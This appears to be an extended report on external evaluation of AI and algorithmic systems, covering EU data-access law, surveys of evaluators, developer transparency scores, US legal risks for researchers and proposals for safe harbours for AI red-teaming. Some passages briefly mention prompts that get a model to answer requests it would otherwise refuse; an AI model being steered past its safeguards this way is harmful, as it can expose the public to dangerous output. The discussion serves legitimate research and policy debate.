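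It is uncertain whether anyone had obtained internal data by late 2026. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. But AlgorithmWatch's announcement, from October 2025, describes only a request for data on how many people still click through to websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Outsiders cannot count those clicks, so the request is a good test of whether researchers can use Article 40 to study the effects of an AI product.

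The rules may change before researchers have much experience with them. *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how the DSA has worked, including what part outside groups should play in enforcing it.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to be careful with internal data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. A record of what someone watched or searched for can reveal their health, religion or sexuality, even with their name removed. Spammers could use details of how a platform detects spam to avoid detection, and competitors could benefit from knowing how it ranks content.

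The rules protect sensitive data mainly by controlling how researchers use it. A regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they analyse the data on a server run by the company or a third party and cannot take a copy. This resembles Casper and colleagues' proposal for examining model weights without releasing them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says commercial concerns can justify stricter security and confidentiality conditions but do not automatically justify a refusal.

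The company also has less control than it would under a private agreement. It should not restrict the software researchers use or make them delete data unless the regulator's request says so. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, could not keep pymetrics' data once their access ended.

These protections hinder research. Only 39% of respondents to the Irish survey had access to a secure processing environment. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that researchers may be unable to show sensitive data to anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers, which makes errors harder to catch.

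A company can also reply that the data does not exist, and Article 40 does not oblige it to collect it. Someone who wants to know whether an advertisement reached fewer Black users may therefore have to infer race from names or locations, as evaluators without legal access do. It is too early to tell how often companies will raise these objections or how regulators will respond.

### Which AI systems fall within the DSA

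On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first chatbot to come under these rules, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI must comply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The researcher Katrin Weller discussed the odd choice of category at a conference in September. According to the summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), ChatGPT was put in this category because it now includes search functions and the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

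This leaves the scope of researchers' rights unclear. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, researchers could seek data on ordinary conversations. Otherwise, someone investigating whether ChatGPT gives women worse career advice might have a right only to data on answers that drew on a web search.

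The public-data route will probably be of little use here, since a conversation is normally visible only to the user. Internal data could show how often real users encounter a failure and when OpenAI changed the model. An evaluator can't learn either of these by sending queries.

Most of the AI systems in the studies described so far fall outside Article 40. A hospital's sepsis model, a court's risk score and a welfare agency's fraud detector are not online platforms or search engines, however many people they affect, and neither is a hiring vendor like pymetrics. The DSA may cover a job advertisement on LinkedIn but not the software that the employer uses to screen applicants.

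Designated companies can also challenge their designations. Amazon and Zalando did so in the EU's General Court and lost, but both have appealed. If either wins, it will no longer have to give researchers data under Article 40.

### Access under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many of the systems the DSA leaves out. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. But the Act gives powers of access to public authorities, and it gives researchers no general right to data.

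Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets the national authorities that supervise high-risk systems obtain a provider's documentation and its training and testing datasets. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the supervising authority to organise tests of the system.

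The Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including the model's source code. An academic could obtain deep access as an appointed expert, but the Commission would choose the model and the purpose of the evaluation, and the expert could not disclose confidential information.

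When certain high-risk systems play a role in a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role. A rejected applicant might learn that a low score counted against them, but one person's explanation cannot show whether the tool rejects women more often than men. An external evaluator would have to find many such applicants and persuade them to share their explanations.

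## What surveys of evaluators report

Few researchers have yet obtained data through these legal rights, so most still depend on what companies choose to share. In October 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research published *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, which includes a survey of its members, who study technology companies and take no money from the largest ones. In the survey, 72% of independent AI researchers named a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work, and 55% of all respondents reported a worsening environment for their personal safety.

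The coalition's announcement omits the number of respondents. With 50 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure would run from about 60% to 84%, and with 500, from 68% to 76%. But a larger sample would not remove the bias in who answers. The coalition campaigns for access to data, and people who have struggled to get data have more reason to join, so the share among all evaluators could well be lower. The safety figure is also hard to interpret because it shows a direction but not how much danger respondents face. The coalition mentions subpoenas from AI companies and threats of deportation, but the 55% could also include people with milder worries.

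Other studies recruited participants differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that carry out algorithmic audits or do closely related work, then surveyed them. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed audit practitioners they found through their professional contacts and then through referrals. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, spoke instead to organisations that develop AI models.

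| Study | Who answered | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | 152 people from the audit field; 10 industry leaders | Anonymous survey; interviews | Published 2022 |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 35 practitioners at 24 organisations in North America and Europe | 27 interviews | Published 2024 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Representatives of for-profit and non-profit model developers | 10 interviews | September 2025 |
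| Coalition for Independent Technology Research | Coalition members, number not announced | Survey | Published October 2026 |

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests the complaint about transparency without relying on evaluators' opinions. It scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, and the average was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

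Several indicators concern things an external evaluator would want to know:

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| How outside researchers can get free credits to query the model | 5 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of the model's abilities | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of the model's risks | 1 |
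| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions may score well by recalling the answers. The results in the first row are better than evaluators' complaints about unannounced updates would suggest. But at least six of the companies do not explain how they number and retire versions, so an outsider may still not know which version produced a given answer.

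The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop does not show how much companies cut back. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged, partly because the old ones gave credit for vague statements. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though some of that fall may also come from the new criteria. Some companies did disclose less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

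Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and the company sells mostly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. A company that has spent far more on a leading consumer model may have more to lose from disclosure.

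Reuel and colleagues studied how developers report on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

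That gap partly reflects how the researchers collected their sources. They scored every developer's report, including those with no evaluation, but found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation is.

The changes over time do not have this problem, because they compare developers' reports with one another. Reporting on environmental costs averaged 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. Each quarter covers only a few models from a changing set of developers, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, including Meta. The average for bias was less steady, falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rising to 1.09 in the next.

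The developers' explanations support what evaluators say. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies don't report on because they want to avoid looking bad. Another said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Ten interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the interviewees were not campaigning for outside access.

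Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a chatbot for bias, but they cannot work out from its answers how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who labelled its data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour conditions, and outside studies hardly covered them either. Even developers may lack some of the facts. One told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers will not reveal a data centre's postcode, which a developer needs to estimate emissions.

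### Access, tools and standards

The practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed named access to data as one of their most frequent problems. One complained about the prices Reddit and Twitter (now X) had begun charging for their APIs, and X's enterprise prices support the complaint. Others said platforms often ask researchers to explain their purpose before granting access, which gives the company advance notice of the test. An auditor at a civil society group said companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

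Not everyone wanted more inside access. One journalist called it potentially "a trap", because a company controls what outsiders can see, and preferred to study a system's outputs, where it affects people's lives. Meta controlled what the outside academics in its 2020 election study could see. But studying outputs is better suited to measuring a disparity than to finding its cause.

Independent data collection takes a lot of work. The same journalist's team almost always had to build its own scrapers, which kept breaking. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and which ones could sensibly be combined.

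Ojewale and colleagues also catalogued 390 audit tools. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and for-profit companies had built three-quarters of those. Just over 40 were for collecting data independently, and these came mostly from non-profits, governments and academics. Nearly half of the catalogue dealt with standards, but many of these tools were statements of principle or checklists, and only 8% of the standards tools included any code or data. The researchers searched in English and found mainly Western tools, so the catalogue may miss many from elsewhere.

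Practitioners wanted better standards even though many already existed. One asked what an auditor should measure once the legal benchmark is settled. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 62% of respondents used existing tools, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. The consequences are visible in New York's published bias audits, where auditors applying the same law calculated impact ratios in different ways.

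Over 65% of respondents also said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. The follow-up to Gender Shades showed that companies can improve quickly after bad publicity, but it covered only three companies, all of which had received a great deal of it.

### Who can pay

Some evaluations are cheap. Imana and colleagues spent about $1,440 on ads to test Meta's remedy for skewed delivery, and Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on their earlier study of Facebook. These sums exclude the researchers' salaries, which are often the larger expense.

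The cost of evaluating a language model depends on how many answers the evaluator needs and how long each one takes to produce. Showing that a rare failure is twice as common for one group as for another can take about 47,000 queries. That comes to $470 if each query is a short question costing one cent, but $47,000 if each asks an AI agent to carry out a long task costing $1. The evaluator would have to pay again after a major update.

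The company under evaluation can usually afford this, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* and the interviews record strong concern about auditors' independence. *Outsider Oversight* points to auditors in other fields who were compromised because the organisation they audited chose, paid or employed them. Free credits create a milder form of dependence. Researchers from the African language-technology community Masakhane used credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) objects that free credits limit evaluators to whatever the provider exposes, and reports finding no established terms for renewing them.

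The coalition says that its researchers face financial pressure more consistently than any other kind. It says that US government bodies have made targeted cuts and that some foundations fear lawsuits or retaliation from the Trump administration if they support research on disinformation or discrimination. The remaining funders, it says, have close ties to Silicon Valley and prefer to support work on long-term, speculative threats. In the coalition's 2025 survey, 85% of researchers already cited a lack of funding, according to an opinion article in TechBullion.

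Part of this trouble extends beyond AI. The research organisation Ithaka S+R surveyed 4,003 researchers at US universities and colleges in late 2025 and found that they were working in an unstable environment. The coalition's announcement also gives no funding totals, so it does not show whether funding for research on present harms has fallen or has grown more slowly than funding for other work.

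Many safety researchers and their funders disagree that these threats are speculative. They argue that a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could cause enormous and irreversible harm, so evaluators must look for the danger before it causes any damage. Wan and colleagues note that several developers had already decided they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model. The two kinds of research also need much of the same access, such as the ability to inspect a model's activations.

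Work by Reuel and colleagues gives some independent support to the coalition's view that present harms get less attention, at least from evaluators who work with developers. They examined reports from groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test models in cooperation with developers, but left these reports out of their dataset because the evaluations dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

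### Evaluators outside rich countries

Most of the evidence in these surveys comes from North America and Europe. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, using public documents instead of interviews. They asked who decided what to test and how to score it, and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models.

African teams led the design of eight projects but fully controlled the resources in only two: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on detecting sentiment in text. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. This result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource but a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's own, although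 a foundation can decline to renew a grant.

Computing power is a constraint. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing resources they need. They also cite research showing that people who use less common languages pay more for the same amount of useful output from a language model. But some projects needed little computing power. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips, and the South African team used its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators.

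In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. No African institution designed the evaluation or analysed the results, and cheaper computing would not have changed that, because the study already ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip.

Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the July 2025 test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any models. There is also no record of Canada running models in any of the three tests, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country chose its role, and the reports may simply describe the leaders' work more fully.

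This division can affect the quality of the results. In the July test, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they had not designed the scoring system. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participating institute get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

### Studies that never happened

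None of these surveys counts the evaluations that obstacles prevented. People who left the field are less likely to receive a survey, so the answers may understate the obstacles' effect. On the other hand, a researcher who names a major barrier may have found a way around it and finished the study.

Researchers' stated plans are also an uncertain guide to what they will do. Respondents to the Irish regulator's survey planned far more applications for internal platform data than regulators across the EU later received. Measuring what research is lost would require following a group of proposed studies from the start and recording which ones the researchers changed or abandoned, and why.

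## Lawsuits, contracts and other legal risks for evaluators

Researchers sometimes abandon a study because a company threatens legal action, even when the law behind the threat is uncertain. In the United States, an external evaluator may face claims under computer-access law, copyright law or a site's terms of service. No court has held any of the researchers or watchdogs described below liable for their tests. But some have spent years defending themselves, and others dropped their studies before anyone sued.

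### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. A computer's owner can also sue over a breach that causes losses of at least $5,000. Congress wrote the law to target hackers, but evaluators often break a website's rules by scraping it or opening fake accounts. Prosecutors and companies could argue that anyone who broke the rules had exceeded their authorised access.

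The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not violated the Act. Under the ruling, someone who is allowed to enter part of a computer does not break this law by entering it for a bad reason.

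In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorised, or whether a contract or written policy can too. A direct warning may also matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after the platform had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. An evaluator who continues after such a letter probably takes a bigger risk than one who has only ignored the terms of service. How the test applies to chatbots is also unclear. A prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse could count as bypassing a barrier or as ordinary use of an open service.

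*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned a planned external evaluation. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the researchers sued the government to establish that it could not prosecute them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a public website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act, because otherwise companies could decide what counts as a crime by writing it into their terms.

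Bates then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a site can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. It added that opening fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites does not by itself justify charges. The policy does not affect private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it.

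### Copyright law's ban on bypassing protections

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An evaluator might violate it by getting around a login, a usage limit or a filter on an AI model.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from US copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. One exemption already covers good-faith research into security flaws, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. Supporters of AI research therefore asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

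In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption from section 1201 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office concluded that the obstacles researchers had described, such as closed accounts and usage limits, came from companies' control over their own services and not from that section.

The refusal did not establish that testing a chatbot violates section 1201, and it would be hard to argue that an ordinary prompt gets round a technical barrier. But researchers still have no clear permission for tests that do get round one. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

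### Terms of service

Contracts are companies' most practical legal tool against evaluators, because companies can write the terms themselves. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden customers to extract output automatically, to try to discover a model's underlying components, or to use its output to develop competing models. A researcher who trains a small bias detector on a chatbot's answers might not know whether the detector counts as a competing model.

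An evaluator who wins on computer-access law can still face a contract claim. The start-up hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 an appeals court found that the scraping probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors used fake profiles, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

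Other commercial scrapers have defeated such claims. In 2024 one judge ruled against Meta because its terms did not cover people who collected public data without logging in. Another, William Alsup, rejected X's contract claims against the data company Bright Data. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that X would be giving itself "de facto copyright ownership" of posts its users had made public. He let X seek permission to amend its complaint.

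An evaluator who collects only what anyone can see without an account faces less legal risk. Such material includes many job listings and product prices, but not personalised feeds and advertisements, and chatbots often require an account too.

A company can also close an account without proving anything in court. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney closed Southen's account after the first results appeared. Southen could still publish those results but could no longer extend or repeat the tests.

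### Platforms against researchers

Facebook stopped two outside studies in 2021 without filing a lawsuit. One was New York University's Ad Observatory, which had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded that the project end and then disabled the accounts of its leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut off their access to the company's ad archive.

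Facebook cited privacy, saying that the extension collected data about people who had not consented and that the company had to act to comply with a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers. Samuel Levine, then a senior FTC official, wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch had used a similar extension on Instagram and found signs that the app favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook told the group that the project had broken the terms of service and might be violating European data protection law. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and ended the project in July 2021. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it was open to other ways of continuing the research. Neither dispute reached a court, so no judge decided whether the researchers had broken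 the law.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit whose reports said that hate speech was spreading on the platform. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, noted that X's claims included breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. X argued that the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a case summary by the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

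In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X could not use a claim about scraping to recover losses caused by advertisers' reactions to the published reports. Its computer-access claim failed because it had not alleged technological harm, such as damage to its systems. Breyer did not rule that researchers may ignore a ban on scraping, so a platform that could show a direct cost from the scraping might do better.

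X maintains on appeal that its complaint concerns "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data", not the report. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that X also calls CCDH an activist organisation and accuses it of manipulating the data to damage X's business. The appeals court heard the case on September 30, 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* described the judges as sceptical. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information.

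X has also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, over a 2023 report that showed ads for well-known brands next to pro-Nazi posts. X said Media Matters had used accounts that followed only extremists and big brands, and had refreshed the feed until these pairings appeared. X claims the report misled readers about how common the pairings were.

X's litigation against Media Matters is expensive to defend against, regardless of who is right. *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Media Matters had spent millions of dollars fighting X. An appeals court had just let X continue parallel suits in Ireland and Singapore because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them. *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026) reported that a Texas judge ordered the group in April 2026 to give X employee lists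 and information about its editorial process.

Government investigations followed the same report, and Media Matters has fared better against them. In 2025 a federal appeals court found that Texas had probably retaliated illegally by demanding the group's internal records (Bloomberg Law, *Media Matters Shielded From Records Bid Over Musk's X Report*, 2025). The FTC also opened an investigation, and Media Matters says the agency agreed to settle after courts ruled in the group's favour.

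### Subpoenas from AI companies

A party to a US lawsuit can demand documents from people who are not part of it. In 2025, OpenAI used this power in its litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the AI policy group Encode and the watchdog The Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode and The Midas Project denied taking Musk's money and objected that the demands went far beyond that question. Encode's general counsel said OpenAI had asked for its private communications about a California AI safety bill.

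The recipient of a subpoena can ask a judge to narrow it, but a group with a handful of staff may struggle to pay for a lawyer. The Midas Project also said that insurers had refused to cover it because of the dispute. Most of these groups campaign on regulation and corporate structure and do not test models, so the episode is only indirect evidence of the risk to evaluators. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said in October 2026 that small nonprofits were facing "aggressive subpoenas from big AI labs", but it did not name the companies or the recipients in its announcement.

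### Visa bans and deportation

The US government has used immigration law against people who study online platforms. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the government considers complicit in censoring Americans. In a December 2025 cable, consular officers were instructed to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign staff, had worked on misinformation, fact-checking or content moderation. If so, officers were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

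That month the European Commission fined X, partly for denying researchers access to public data. The court called the fine the catalyst for Rubio's decision to bar five people from the United States. He accused them of leading organised efforts to make American platforms suppress views they opposed. One of the five was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the other four worked for nonprofits that study or combat online abuse and disinformation.

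One of the four was Imran Ahmed, a permanent US resident and head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), whom Rubio also declared deportable. CCDH does more than evaluate, since it also presses advertisers and platforms to act on its findings, but its research includes AI systems. In CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026), Ahmed cites its finding that the chatbot Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 depicting children.

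The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which formed in 2022 after Facebook's dispute with the New York University researchers, challenged the policy in March 2026. It has about 500 members in 47 countries. Some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking publicly or made plans to leave the country, and the coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* reported that the government argued the coalition itself had suffered no injury.

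On July 14 the court suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising people for their viewpoint. The judge did not rule on any individual visa refusal or deportation, and declined to order wider protection for members against retaliation because they had not shown a concrete threat beyond the policy. In late October the suspension was still in force and the parties were arguing over what it covered, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

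However, New York judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own lawsuit on September 8, as Singh and Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*. Preska said that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals ruling left the court without jurisdiction to hear them. An earlier order against detaining Ahmed was to remain in place for five business days to allow time for an appeal, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked the judge to extend it. A ruling against the general policy therefore did not settle the case of Ahmed, the one researcher the government had already declared deportable.

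### Trade secrets in court

People who challenge a software-based decision about themselves often find that the supplier treats its method as a trade secret. Courts have disagreed about how much of the method a person needs to know.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge should not have considered his COMPAS risk score at sentencing, because the developer, Northpointe, kept its calculation secret. The state's supreme court disagreed, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used to produce the score, and that the score had not decided the sentence. But it required future sentencing reports to warn judges that the method is secret and that studies suggest such scores may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants. Defendants who find an error in the inputs, such as a wrong conviction date, still cannot tell how much it raised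 their score.

Houston's school district used secret software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. Correcting one teacher's score could change every other teacher's, which gave the district a reason not to correct mistakes promptly.

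Smith did not require SAS to publish its code. Smith wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret method that people cannot check, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. The district settled before trial and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. Smith's reasoning depends on due process, which binds public bodies, so it would not help someone rejected by a private employer.

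European data protection law also applies to private companies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the credit company had used their personal data to reach the result. Supplying a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could.

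If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's rights. A judge may therefore see details that the customer never sees. Like the AI Act's right to an explanation, the ruling helps individuals but gives researchers no access to other customers' records.

### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

In US civil cases each side must hand over relevant documents and data, a process called discovery. Lawyers and their experts can obtain scores, training data, customers' settings and internal emails, which outside evaluators almost never see. Discovery can also expose evaluators, as when X used it to obtain Media Matters' employee lists.

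The most closely watched example in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims and says its customers control their hiring decisions. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools.

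In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin found that the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was enough to count as a common policy. Workday's objection is plausible, because results at pymetrics varied greatly between positions. Workday can present evidence after discovery, and the records could then show whether a disparity exists across employers or only at some of them.

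The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact at all. Lin let the claim proceed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin also kept claims under California law in June and refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim in July.

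None of these rulings is a finding that Workday's tools discriminate. The lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge deciding a motion to dismiss asks whether there would be a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. The case was in discovery as of April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*.

Discovery is slow (Mobley's case is nearly four years old), and outsiders may never see the evidence it produces. Courts often let companies mark records as confidential, which stops the plaintiffs' experts from publishing them, and many cases settle before a trial could make the evidence public.

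### Safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for such tests. To keep the company from choosing only friendly researchers, a university or other independent body could vet applicants, and researchers who lost an account could appeal.

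Companies and governments have adopted parts of this idea:

| Protection | Who or what it covers | Main gap for external evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy (2022) | Good-faith security research | Private lawsuits |
| US copyright exemption | Bypassing protections to find security flaws | Tests for bias |
| AI companies' vulnerability policies | Usually security flaws that researchers report to the company | Often bias and other harmful answers |
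| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Independent evaluators of the most advanced models, under set conditions | Companies that did not sign, such as Meta; most hiring and credit tools |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Collection of public data from the largest online services | AI systems outside those services |

The EU code comes closest to the original proposal. Developers that signed its chapter on safety and security, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for their tests or published findings. In return, evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not misuse users' data or create serious risks to public safety. But the code is voluntary, and the chapter concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so someone testing a chatbot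 for hiring bias may not be covered.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. In 2023, US senators reintroduced a bill to protect researchers and journalists who collect data from platforms, but it lapsed without a vote by the full Senate.

The main objection to safe harbours is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may be testing its safeguards or may want the recipe, and the first few prompts could look the same. The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour than the legal one, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether to close an account. Before suing, it can consider what the person did afterwards, such as whether they reported the flaw. Vetting researchers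 in advance would help, but it would exclude people who find a problem by accident, and the company would learn who was testing it.

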